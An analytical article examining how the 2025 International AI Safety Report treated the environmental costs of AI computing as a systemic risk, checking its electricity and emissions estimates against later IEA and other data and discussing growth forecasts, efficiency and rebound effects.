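# The environmental costs of AI computing as a systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report

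## What did the 2025 report say about AI's environmental costs, and why did it call them a systemic risk?

The environmental costs of artificial intelligence (AI) come from the hardware that companies use to build and run it in data centres, which are buildings full of networked servers. The servers and their cooling equipment use electricity, which adds greenhouse gases to the atmosphere when it comes from coal or gas. Many cooling systems also evaporate water. Factories use more energy and water to make the chips, which owners eventually throw away.

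Yoshua Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, lists AI's environmental costs among the risks of AI. It gives them their own section, 2.3.4, "Risks to the environment", in the same chapter as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI.

### The report and its classes of risk

The project began in November 2023, when governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a common scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributors. The first full edition ("the 2025 report") had 96, including an advisory panel with nominees from the 30 countries, the European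 Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The British government supplied staff, but the experts had full discretion over the content. They considered evidence published before 5 December 2024 and recommended no policies. They took the environmental figures from company reports, academic papers and bodies such as the International Energy Agency, and made no measurements of their own.

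The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. It excludes narrow AI, which does one specific job, such as ranking search results. This distinction is hard to apply in the environmental section because data centres run both kinds of AI along with a great deal of ordinary computing, and companies publish too little information to tell them apart.

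Bengio and his co-writers sorted the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI, for instance through fake content, manipulation of public opinion, hacking, or biological and chemical attacks. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended, such as unreliable answers, bias and, in hypothetical future cases, loss of control. The remaining class, systemic risks, has six members:

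- disruption of the labour market
- a global divide in AI research and development
- market concentration and single points of failure
- risks to the environment
- risks to privacy
- copyright infringement

The interim version had almost the same six headings.

The report's glossary defines systemic risks as broader societal risks that come with developing and deploying general-purpose AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models or systems". The definition therefore concerns the source of a harm and sets no minimum size. Environmental costs qualify because they come from the amount of computing that society does. A data centre can strain a local grid or water supply even when every model in it works perfectly and every user means well. Section 2.3.4 gives no separate argument that these costs are systemic.

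European Union law defines "systemic risk" differently, as the report's glossary notes. In the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and it must have a significant impact. Under that definition, a regulator looks first at what a model can do, and its electricity use is at most a secondary concern. Applying the EU definition to the 2025 report would therefore overstate the report's claim about the environment. The Act's reporting rules do address energy, but Bengio and his co-authors objected that such rules concentrate on building models and neglect the energy used for data processing and everyday use.

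### The argument of section 2.3.4

The argument starts from how developers improve their models, most directly by letting them learn from more examples. To absorb more data, a model needs more parameters, the internal numbers it learns from the data, and developers increase the two roughly in proportion. More parameters mean more calculation, both in training, when developers build the model, and in use (also called inference), when the model answers requests. The report uses "compute" to mean the chips, software and data centres that do this work. It attributes most of the recent progress in general-purpose AI to a rapid increase in compute.

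Chips, cooling equipment and the networks that carry requests and answers between users and data centres all use electricity. Preparing training data also uses energy. The International AI Safety Report found strong evidence that everyday use consumes more energy overall than training, because many small requests add up, although training tends to get more public attention. After the writing period had closed, OpenAI released test results for its o3 model, which owed part of its success to extra computation on each problem. Bengio added a note naming energy use among the risks to which the results were relevant.

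Analysts measure a sector's yearly electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. They measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), which puts methane and other greenhouse gases on a common scale with carbon dioxide. Meta estimated that training its Llama 3 family of models produced 11,380 tCO2e.

AI computing also uses water, which evaporates in the cooling systems of data centres and of the power stations that supply them. Chip factories need water too. Making, transporting and disposing of the equipment causes further emissions. The International AI Safety Report treated these costs as less well understood than electricity use.

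The emissions from a given amount of computing depend on the source of its electricity. Technology companies have been buying more renewable energy, but coal and natural gas still supply a significant part of the power for AI computing worldwide. Two identical computing jobs can have quite different emissions depending on where and at what time of day they run. Many companies also buy carbon offsets, paying for emission cuts or clean energy somewhere else. The report expressed caution about offsets because they only help if the cuts would not have happened anyway, which is hard to verify.

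The forecast depends on demand for computing growing faster than efficiency. The energy needed for each unit of computation falls by an estimated 26% a year, but the compute used for training has been growing about fourfold a year. Efficiency gains may also encourage people to use more computing, which is known as the rebound effect. As evidence of growing demand, the International AI Safety Report cited companies' own environmental reports. Google had linked its rising emissions to AI, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, had written that language models posed "severe challenges" to its plans for green data centres. The report concluded that environmental impacts would keep pace with demand unless hardware or algorithms advanced significantly or the electricity system changed substantially.

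The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute, but the efficiency step is weaker. The fourfold growth rate is for training, whereas the same section attributes more energy consumption to using AI than to training it, so comparing that rate with efficiency gains does not establish how fast total demand will rise. Efficiency has also offset rapid growth before. Between 2010 and 2020, global internet traffic grew more than tenfold while data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%. The International AI Safety Report cites this precedent as a warning against simply extending a trend, and allows that a breakthrough in algorithms could have a similar effect on AI.

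The International AI Safety Report found "no silver bullet" among the remedies. Wind and solar power cannot yet supply data centres everywhere without interruption, because there is not enough storage and there are too few transmission lines. Several companies had turned to nuclear energy. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of a reopened plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years. Google had signed up for small modular reactors, which by one estimate leave 2 to 30 times more waste per unit of energy than large reactors do. Pausing work at peak hours cuts emissions by nearly 30% in some regions, but this is hardly practical when a user is waiting for an answer. Some remedies also conflict with each other, since a nuclear plant needs more cooling water than a gas plant. The report also mentioned, without endorsing, a few tools for governments, including limits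 on training resources and tradable energy budgets.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 called general-purpose AI a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to global environmental impacts. "Moderate" is fair, since estimates put AI at a fraction of one per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The case for concern therefore rests mostly on the rapid growth. The interim version had already covered that growth in about a page, warning that AI could become the largest user of electricity in data centres. The full edition added discussion of rebound effects, offsets and the difficulties for policymakers.

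The 2025 report acknowledges that both parts of its verdict are uncertain. No precise estimate existed of general-purpose AI's total energy use, emissions or material use. Researchers can estimate these more easily for a single model than for the whole sector, so they used data for all data centres and assumed that AI caused much of the growth. Even less information was available about hardware, because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips and they keep their processes secret.

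The section ends with three difficulties for policymakers, one of which is poor disclosure. Existing rules do not require developers to report training separately from use, or general-purpose AI separately from other kinds of AI.

It is also impossible to tell from the amount of computation alone what it is used for. AI can help chemists find a better battery and oil companies find more oil, and nobody had a robust way to weigh these indirect effects against the direct environmental effects of computing. Researchers also do not know how much computation a given ability requires, so a government that wanted to cap the energy used to generate an image would have little basis for choosing a limit.

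The last difficulty is that rapid change makes any forecast unreliable. Of the three, the lack of disclosure looks the easiest to fix by law, and it makes the other two harder to study.

### The 2026 edition and the United Nations panel

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped environmental costs from the second edition, published in February 2026. They narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They cut the list of systemic risks from six to two, keeping labour markets and adding human autonomy, which covers harms such as the loss of critical thinking in people who rely on AI tools.

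The definition of systemic risk also changed slightly. Bengio and colleagues now tie it to the "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI" across society and the economy. Environmental costs would still fit that definition, since widespread deployment generates the work that data centres do, but the new scope excluded them.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that the report's scope was narrowed after "extensive consultation". He reasoned that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues cited the Bletchley summit declaration in support, which had stressed the particular safety risks of frontier AI while also recognising broader impacts.

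The 2025 report had already found the data thin, so uncertainty alone is a weak reason for leaving out the environment. The remaining subjects, such as hacking, loss of control and job losses, all result from what AI can do, whereas the environmental costs come from the electricity and water it consumes. The wish to divide the work with the UN panel is a more persuasive reason, although the panel had not yet published its first report when the second edition came out.

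The 2026 edition still discussed energy, but as a possible limit on computing rather than as part of computing's effect on the environment. Bengio and colleagues reported a projection that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, enough to power millions of American homes, and judged that energy supply would probably not stop the growth of compute before the end of the decade. They also included four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the one where progress slows, energy and natural resources are among the bottlenecks.

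The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. According to a United Nations announcement, its 40 scientists and experts serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he now helps lead the body to which his own report had left the wider questions. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July 2026 and addresses AI's environmental costs. The report's web page lists seven domains, one of which groups environmental implications with security and systems.

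In its chapter on gaps, the United Nations panel listed "Environment and resources" among the areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It had no doubt that the expansion of AI is increasing energy and water consumption, emissions, electronic waste and the pressure on supplies of critical minerals. But it found that standardised measurement and reporting were missing across the whole life of an AI system, much the same gap that Bengio and his colleagues had described eighteen months earlier. The panel also called for more study of the AI supply chain, from the extraction of raw materials to the disposal of hardware.

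Other parts of the UN were already working on the question. In June 2026, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), an article from the UN's information centre for western Europe, included a warning that AI's footprint was growing fast enough to strain the planet's natural resources. The panel planned a series of short thematic briefs, and the first example it named was AI and the environment. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

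## How much electricity does AI use, and how much carbon does it emit?

The 2025 International AI Safety Report estimates that AI causes between 0.06% and 0.17% of global greenhouse gas emissions. This figure is the product of two other estimates, so it is easy to reproduce and test.

### The emissions estimate

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres and the networks that carry their data emitted 330 million tCO2e in 2020. This was just under 1% of the emissions from energy use and 0.6% of all greenhouse gas emissions, a larger total that includes farming and industrial processes. Other estimates gave AI between 10% and 28% of the energy that data centres use. Multiplying gives two ranges:

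- AI's share of energy-related emissions runs from 1% × 10% = 0.1% to 1% × 28% = 0.28%.
- AI's share of all emissions runs from 0.6% × 10% = 0.06% to 0.6% × 28% = 0.17%.

In tonnes, that is between 33 million and 92 million a year.

The emissions figure covers both data centres and networks, but the AI share is for data centres alone. In 2022 networks used 260–360 TWh and data centres 240–340 TWh, so data centres accounted for only about half of the combined electricity use. Multiplying the emissions figure by the AI share would be correct only if AI also used 10–28% of the networks' electricity. This is doubtful, because network equipment draws most of its power even when idle (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*). Excluding networks roughly halves the estimate, to 0.03–0.08% of all emissions.

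The range also combines emissions from 2020 with estimates of AI's share published in 2023 and 2024. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, estimates that data centres' electricity use grew 12% a year over the previous five years, so it was more than 50% higher in 2024 than in 2020. This mismatch makes the range too low, which partly offsets the first error. If the electricity had become no cleaner, correcting both errors would lower the original range by only about a quarter.

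The International AI Safety Report is also inconsistent about what the 10–28% measures. It describes the figure as AI's share of data centre "energy use" in one place and of "energy capacity" in another, and elsewhere it gives AI 10–30% of "workloads". These shares can differ widely. Machine learning (the technique behind modern AI) accounted for 70–80% of the arithmetic at Google between 2019 and 2021 but only 10–15% of the company's energy use, according to Patterson and colleagues, who work there. The 10–28% also includes narrow AI, so the share for general-purpose AI must be lower.

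### Electricity use in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 report gives two totals for data centres' electricity use in 2022, 240–340 TWh and 460 TWh. The difference is very probably cryptocurrency mining, which the lower range explicitly excludes. Mining used another 100–150 TWh, and adding it gives a range of 340–490 TWh, which includes the 460 TWh figure. Comparing 460 TWh with the IEA's later figure of 415 TWh for 2024 would make it look as if consumption had fallen.

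Data centres' electricity use has risen quickly. The IEA put it at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Global electricity demand grew by 3% over the same period, according to the IEA's 2026 statement *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres now use about 1.7% of the world's electricity.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI's energy use, cites another total, by the research firm Gartner, of 447 TWh in 2025, rising to 565 TWh in 2026. The two totals for 2025 differ by about 8%, a small gap given how little the sector publishes.

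AI's share of data centre electricity is harder to establish. Gartner attributes 31% of the 2026 total, or about 175 TWh, to servers optimised for AI. The IEA's growth rates allow a rough check. In 2025, consumption rose by 50% in AI-focused data centres and by 70 TWh across all data centres. If the other data centres grew by 9%, the yearly rate that the IEA projects for conventional servers, then the AI-focused ones used about 120 TWh in 2025, a quarter of the sector's electricity and around 0.4% of the world's. If the others did not grow, the figure could be as high as 210 TWh. This check is imperfect because plenty of AI runs in ordinary data centres, but both methods put AI's share near or above the top of the old 10–28% range.

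These numbers allow a new emissions estimate that excludes the networks. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes now. If AI is responsible for 25–31% of that, it emits around 45–55 million tonnes a year, or about 0.1% of all greenhouse gas emissions. This is in the middle of the range in the 2025 report. The report's headline estimate is therefore more accurate than its method would suggest, mainly because AI's emissions have since grown to match it.

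### From electricity to carbon

The calculation is more direct for a single model. Patterson and colleagues multiply the hours of training by the number of processors and the average power each one draws to get the energy used by the servers. They then multiply this by one factor for the building's energy overhead and another for the carbon emitted per unit of electricity.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so the best possible value is 1.0. The most efficient large data centres report about 1.1, and the industry average is around 1.6. A job that needs 100 kWh at the servers therefore uses 110 kWh in an efficient centre and 160 kWh in an average one, and moving it to the efficient centre saves almost a third of the electricity. Most of the difference is cooling, which takes about 7% of the electricity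 in efficient large centres and over 30% in less efficient company-owned ones, according to the IEA. PUE doesn't measure the efficiency of the servers themselves, so a data centre full of inefficient chips can still have a PUE of 1.1.

The carbon intensity of the electricity supply varies much more. OpenAI used about 1.3 million kWh to train GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2020. At 429 grams of CO2e per kWh, the average for American data centres that year, this comes to about 550 tCO2e. Google trained GLaM, a larger language model, with 2.8 times less energy in Oklahoma, where its electricity supply emitted 88 grams per kWh. GLaM's training emissions were about 14 times lower, and the location contributed more to the reduction than the better chips and design did.

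Meta's figure of 11,380 tCO2e for the Llama 3 family is about twenty times the GPT-3 figure and equals the emissions from a year's driving by 2,708 petrol cars. That is a lot for one family of models but very little for a large technology company. Google emitted 14.3 million tCO2e in 2023, over a thousand times as much. Its emissions were 13% higher than in 2022 and 48% higher than in 2019, a rise that Google linked to AI. The total covers all of Google's services, including those that don't use AI, so it is not an estimate of AI's emissions.

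Some recent evidence suggests that data centres run on unusually dirty power. Guidi et al. (2024), cited by Bengio et al., calculated an average of 548 grams of CO2 per kWh for data centres in the United States, almost 50% above the national average. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figures, which imply about 360 grams for data centres worldwide. American centres make up a large part of the world total, so for both figures to be right, the rest would have to run on very clean electricity. Many of those are in China, where coal is the main fuel, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

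Outside estimates have been badly wrong before. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated that Google's automated search for a better language model had emitted 284 tonnes. *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, gives the true figure as 3.2 tonnes. The Massachusetts team had assumed older chips and an average data centre, and had not realised that Google ran the search on a smaller version of the task. Other writers then mistook the emissions from the search for those from training the resulting model, which were 2.4 kilograms. Patterson and colleagues call the original error understandable, since Google had not published the energy data. Strubell later joined the writing group of the 2025 report.

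### Training and everyday use

The claim that using AI takes more energy than training it rests largely on figures from Google and Meta. The International AI Safety Report puts use at 60–70% of the energy for AI at the two companies, training at "0–40%" and development at 10%.

The "0" looks like a misprint for 20. Patterson gives Google's split as three-fifths for use and two-fifths for training. *Sustainable AI*, by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, reports a ratio of 10:20:70 between experimentation, training and use at Meta. Training therefore took 20–40% at the two companies. Meta's ratio describes the power capacity set aside for each activity, which is not quite the same as the energy consumed.

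Both sets of figures are old. Google took its measurements during one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of Meta's AI at the time ranked posts and recommended content. The split between training and use also depended heavily on the model. Use produced 65% of the emissions from Meta's translation model, but only about half of those from its recommendation models, which Meta retrained constantly. The figures are therefore good evidence about narrow AI at two companies, but only indirect evidence about chatbots.

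*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) calculates a model's carbon footprint by adding the energy used to train it to the energy per request times the number of requests, then multiplying the total by the carbon intensity of the electricity. Training a model happens once, while requests keep adding up, so use should eventually consume more energy than training. Training GPT-3 took 1.3 million kWh, enough for about 3.8 billion short chatbot answers at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) each, a recent figure from OpenAI. ChatGPT users were sending a billion messages a day by December 2024, a rate that would reach that total in four days. Newer models take far more energy to train, and companies replace them often, so in practice use takes longer to overtake training.

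A more recent review of AI's systemic environmental risks, *Expert Assessment* (2025), also says that use is "increasingly regarded" as the main source of AI's operational footprint. Another review, *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), finds that the carbon footprint of use can grow substantially larger than that of training. Neither review gives measured figures for training and use from a company that runs a leading chatbot. Use probably now accounts for most of the footprint, but its share is unknown.

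### Energy per request

Estimates of the electricity used for a single chatbot answer used to vary widely. In 2023, one researcher put a ChatGPT request at about 3 Wh. The newer figures that Bahi collected are much lower and closer together. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini app in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining the method, and the research group Epoch AI modelled about 0.3 Wh. For comparison, Google put a web search at 0.3 Wh in 2009.

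Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what people count. Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle reserve machines, and cooling. Counting only the active chips gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompts. A median is also little affected by the few very long requests that may use much of the energy, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total.

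The kind of task affects the energy estimate far more than the choice of method does. The table gives Bahi's central values and the continuous power needed for a billion such tasks a day. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a job in many steps, such as writing and testing software.

| Task | Energy per task (Wh) | Range of estimates (Wh) | Power for a billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 14 megawatts |
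| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 50 megawatts |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 200 megawatts |
| Short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 5,200 megawatts |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 6,300 megawatts |

The figures in the lower rows are much less certain. The agent figure comes from one person's usage logs and depends on assumptions about how much energy a model uses to reprocess its earlier work, which no company discloses. The video figures come from open models that anyone can run, because no provider has published measurements for its best commercial models.

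Short text answers account for only a small share of AI's electricity use, even though there are so many of them. AI-focused data centres drew an average of about 14,000 megawatts in 2025, on the rough estimate above. A billion short answers a day would need a thousandth of that, and ten billion would need 1%. The rest must go to heavier tasks, training, idle machines and the AI inside other products such as search and advertising, but nobody outside the companies knows the proportions.

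Widespread use of agents could require a lot of electricity. In Bahi's hypothetical, a billion people each request twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, which would take about 63,000 megawatts, nearly as much as Gartner expects all the world's data centres to draw in 2026. The scenario is meant to illustrate scale and ignores future efficiency gains. Past gains have been large. Google, for example, reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

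People disagree about whether to focus on the energy used by a single AI request or by all requests combined. Those who emphasise the single request can point to the IEA's calculation that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use. On this view, worrying about asking a chatbot a question is misplaced. *Expert Assessment* argues instead that billions of daily queries add up to a major sustainability concern. A better argument for that side comes from the IEA's own finding that video, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query, and their use is growing.

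The figure for individual use is the right one for somebody deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it has little bearing on whether AI is a systemic risk, because the effects on power stations and the climate depend on total use. A low figure for text would be reassuring about the total only if text made up most of what AI did.

### Local concentration

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power station emits it, but electricity shortages are local. Data centres used about 4.4% of the electricity in the United States in 2023, close to 3% in China and roughly 2% in the European Union. They used over 20% in Ireland. Data centre consumption per person in 2024 ranged from about 540 kWh in the United States to less than 1 kWh in Africa, according to the IEA.

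Companies tend to build data centres close together, which concentrates their electricity demand, while electric cars spread theirs over a whole country. A data centre can also open in two or three years, while power lines and power stations usually take longer. AI also puts an unusual load on the grid. The IEA reports repeated swings in power demand of more than half of a centre's rated server capacity within a second, which operators have to smooth out with batteries or other storage.

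The effect of data centres on electricity bills depends on the grid. A new data centre can require new power stations and power lines where supply is already tight, and raise prices if other customers share the cost. If the grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can instead lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Data centres' share of global electricity use, under 2%, is therefore a poor guide to their effect on a particular region.

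## How fast will AI's electricity use grow?

The 2025 report relied on other organisations' growth forecasts, which can now be checked against almost two years of newer data.

### How the forecasts have fared

One forecast had the electricity demand of data centres and cryptocurrency mining rising from 460 TWh in 2022 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, which was far too high. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and another year of 17% growth would take them to about 567 TWh in 2026. Adding the 100–150 TWh that mining used in 2022 gives about 670–720 TWh, some 300 TWh short of the forecast. Even with the higher figure for mining, data centres' demand would have to grow by 75% in one year for the total to reach 1,000 TWh.

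The 2025 report quoted only the top of the range in the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, which projected electricity use of between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central case of just over 800 TWh. Actual use will probably be below the central case but within the range.

The 2025 report reproduces a chart by George Kamiya and Vlad Coroamă (2024) in which forecasts of electricity use by US data centres in 2030 range from 270 to 930 TWh. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in December 2024 that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023. Their use would have to grow by 6% a year from that level to reach 270 TWh in 2030, or by 27% a year to reach 930 TWh. The laboratory projected 325–580 TWh by 2028, which implies growth of 13–27% a year. Even at 13%, consumption would pass 270 TWh in 2027, so the bottom of the 2030 range looks too low.

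The top of the range, 930 TWh, also looks doubtful. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total US electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year from 2026 to 2030. That is about 400 TWh over five years. To reach 930 TWh, data centres alone would have to add about 750 TWh to their 2023 level.

The IEA's forecast that data centres would account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand from 2023 to 2030 has held up best. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, which reports a different IEA outlook, puts world consumption at 28,200 TWh in 2025 and 33,600 TWh in 2030. Data centres would account for 465 TWh of this 5,400 TWh increase, or 8.6%, if they reach the 950 TWh that the IEA now projects. Most of the growth would come from other uses, such as industry, electric cars and air conditioning.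 Even so, data centres' share of the growth would be about five times their 1.7% share of current consumption.

### Efficiency against demand

The 2025 report argues that efficiency cannot keep up with demand because training compute grows fourfold each year while the energy used per computation falls by 26%. At those rates, the energy used for training would roughly triple every year (4 × 0.74 = 2.96).

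The efficiency figure is sound. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) reports that the performance per watt of leading AI chips improves by 30–40% a year, which means that energy per computation falls by 23–29% a year.

But the sector as a whole cannot grow threefold a year. Suppose training used 30 TWh in 2025, roughly a fifth of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used. If that amount tripled every year, training alone would need about 7,300 TWh in 2030, more than a fifth of the world's electricity.

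The fourfold rate applies to training individual leading models. A developer can enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips from other work or by running them for longer, so one run can grow much faster than the company's total. Training is also only part of AI's electricity use. Conventional servers still use most of the electricity in data centres, and their use is growing more slowly.

The 26% doesn't include improvements in software. The IEA cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language performance has halved about every eight months, a fall of roughly 65% a year. Together with better chips, this cuts the energy needed for the same performance by nearly three-quarters a year (0.35 × 0.74 = 0.26 of the previous year's energy). Developers have used much of this saving to build more capable models, so their electricity use has kept rising.

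In the 2010s, efficiency kept pace with demand. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet and colleagues, found that data centres' electricity use rose 6% from 2010 to 2018. The number of computing workloads rose about 6.5-fold over those years, so the energy per workload fell by roughly 84%. The 2025 report cites the 6% rise but wrongly dates it to 2010 to 2020.

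The two extra years matter because consumption had begun to climb by then, at least in the United States. The Lawrence Berkeley study estimates that American data centres used 58 TWh in 2014, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Their consumption grew 7% a year up to 2018 and 18% a year afterwards, and AI servers were an important cause of the faster growth.

Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. They came when companies moved work from half-idle servers in small rooms to large data centres with efficient cooling. In the best centres, removing the remaining energy overhead would save just 9%.

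Human attention also limited demand in the 2010s, since people can watch only so much video. An AI agent can keep working with nobody waiting for its answer, as the IEA points out, so this limit may no longer apply. The precedent shows that computing can grow rapidly without rapid growth in electricity use, but it is weak evidence that this will happen with AI.

### The rebound effect

The 2025 report's glossary defines the "rebound effect" as a partial loss of the savings expected from better efficiency. The main text uses the term for a stronger claim, that better efficiency has tended to increase total energy use.

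The glossary's example of a car shows the difference. Someone who drives 10,000 km a year in a car that travels 10 km per litre uses 1,000 litres of petrol. A car that travels 25% further per litre would use 800 litres, a saving of 20% rather than the 25% the glossary implies. If cheaper driving leads the owner to drive 11,000 km, the car uses 880 litres, and the rebound cancels 80 of the 200 litres saved, or 40%. Petrol use would rise above 1,000 litres only if the owner drove more than 12,500 km.

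Economists call that last outcome backfire, or the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865. He thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate the economical use of fuel with lower consumption, as *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) recounts.

The 2025 report says that economists "have found" backfire for earlier technologies and cites a 1992 article by Harry Saunders. But Saunders used theoretical models of economic growth to show that backfire could happen under certain assumptions. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), a study of rebound in the use of materials, calls backfire "at least a reasonable hypothesis" and acknowledges that some authors deny it. The 2025 report therefore states the claim about backfire too confidently.

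Backfire requires elastic demand, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), meaning that use must grow by more than enough to offset the saving on each task. How much cheaper AI becomes depends on the kind of efficiency gain, because chips cost far more than electricity. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or $4,000–5,000 a year when spread over ten years. Running one kilowatt continuously costs about $530 a year at 6 cents per kWh, a low American price.

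An improvement that halved only the electricity bill would thus cut the total cost by about 5%, too little to attract many more users. Software that halves the computation behind each answer also reduces the number of chips needed, so it could cut the cost by nearly half. Rebound should therefore be much stronger after software improvements, which have also produced some of the largest energy savings.

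Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford apply the Jevons paradox to AI in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025). They argue that technical efficiency alone will not guarantee less environmental harm, because business incentives and government policy also affect what happens to the savings. *Expert Assessment*, which cites them, goes further, claiming that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in new markets and new demand, with a net negative effect.

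Growth after an efficiency gain does not prove that the gain caused it. People may use more AI because the models have improved, or because software companies have built it into their products. Masanet's figures for 2010 to 2018 are consistent with either a large rebound or none. If demand for computing would have stayed flat without the efficiency gains, the rebound cancelled all of the savings and a little more. If demand would have grown 6.5-fold anyway, there was no rebound, and efficiency prevented a huge rise in electricity use. Some rebound in AI is very likely, but nobody has shown that efficiency makes AI's total electricity use higher than it would otherwise be.

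AI can also increase energy use outside data centres. *Expert Assessment* describes an indirect rebound, in which people spend the time or money that AI saves them on other things that use resources. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Even 1% of the world's final energy consumption is about 1,200 TWh, more than data centres are expected to use in 2030. But known uses of AI in industry, buildings and power systems could save about 3% if companies adopted them widely. Whether they raise or lower energy demand, these indirect effects could easily be larger than data centres' own electricity use.

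### The outlook to 2030 and beyond

The IEA's central projection for 2030 rose only slightly, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh a year later. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article by a peer reviewer of the 2025 version, notes that the only significant revision was to the fast-growth scenario, which the IEA lowered for the next few years.

The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, which would take growth of about 14% a year, slightly below the 17% of 2025. In that projection, AI-focused data centres more than triple their consumption, to about 465 TWh. This means growth of roughly 25–30% a year, little more than half their 50% growth in 2025. If they kept growing at 50% a year, they would use roughly 900–1,100 TWh in 2030, about as much as the IEA expects for all data centres.

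The IEA's November 2026 outlook gave a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). The figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes firmly developed government policies even if they are not yet in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). It may not be a real increase on the April publication, which already projected that power stations would generate over 1,000 TWh for data centres, presumably because some of the electricity is lost before it reaches them.

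The projection depends on both how fast the energy used per task falls and how far use shifts to tasks that need more energy. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, but a small shift to more energy-intensive tasks can cancel a gain that large. If an agent task uses 1,000 times as much energy as a text answer, and one request in a hundred switches from text to an agent, the average energy per request rises elevenfold.

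For the next few years, however, supply may matter more than either trend. The IEA bases its model on the number of servers that manufacturers ship, and several shortages limit how many can be made and connected:

- Gas turbines take around five years to arrive, and transformers two to three.
- A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places.
- The shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need could last until at least late 2027. Current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year.

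While chips are scarce, companies have good reason to keep all of them in use. More efficient software would then let companies answer more requests but would not reduce their electricity use.

Applications to connect to the grid are a poor guide to future demand. By January 2026, large customers in Texas, mostly data centres, had applied for over 230 gigawatts, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects. Local opposition has also stopped or delayed some projects, including 20 in the United States worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

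Growth also depends on investors. The IEA expects data centres to need $3.9 trillion between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. Its slow-growth scenario includes weak AI revenue and higher interest rates. The physical shortages should ease after 2030, and the IEA thinks consumption could then exceed its central projection. The forecast for 2030 is therefore fairly robust against a surge in demand, but forecasts for 2035 are much less robust.

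### Cleaner electricity

The climate effect of this growth depends on which power stations supply the extra electricity. The table combines the IEA's projection for 2030 with typical emissions from burning coal and gas.

| Source | Electricity for data centres in 2030 (TWh) | CO2 per kWh (grams) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural gas | 340 | 400 | 140 |
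| Coal | about 200 | 900 | 180 |
| Nuclear | 120 | 0 | 0 |

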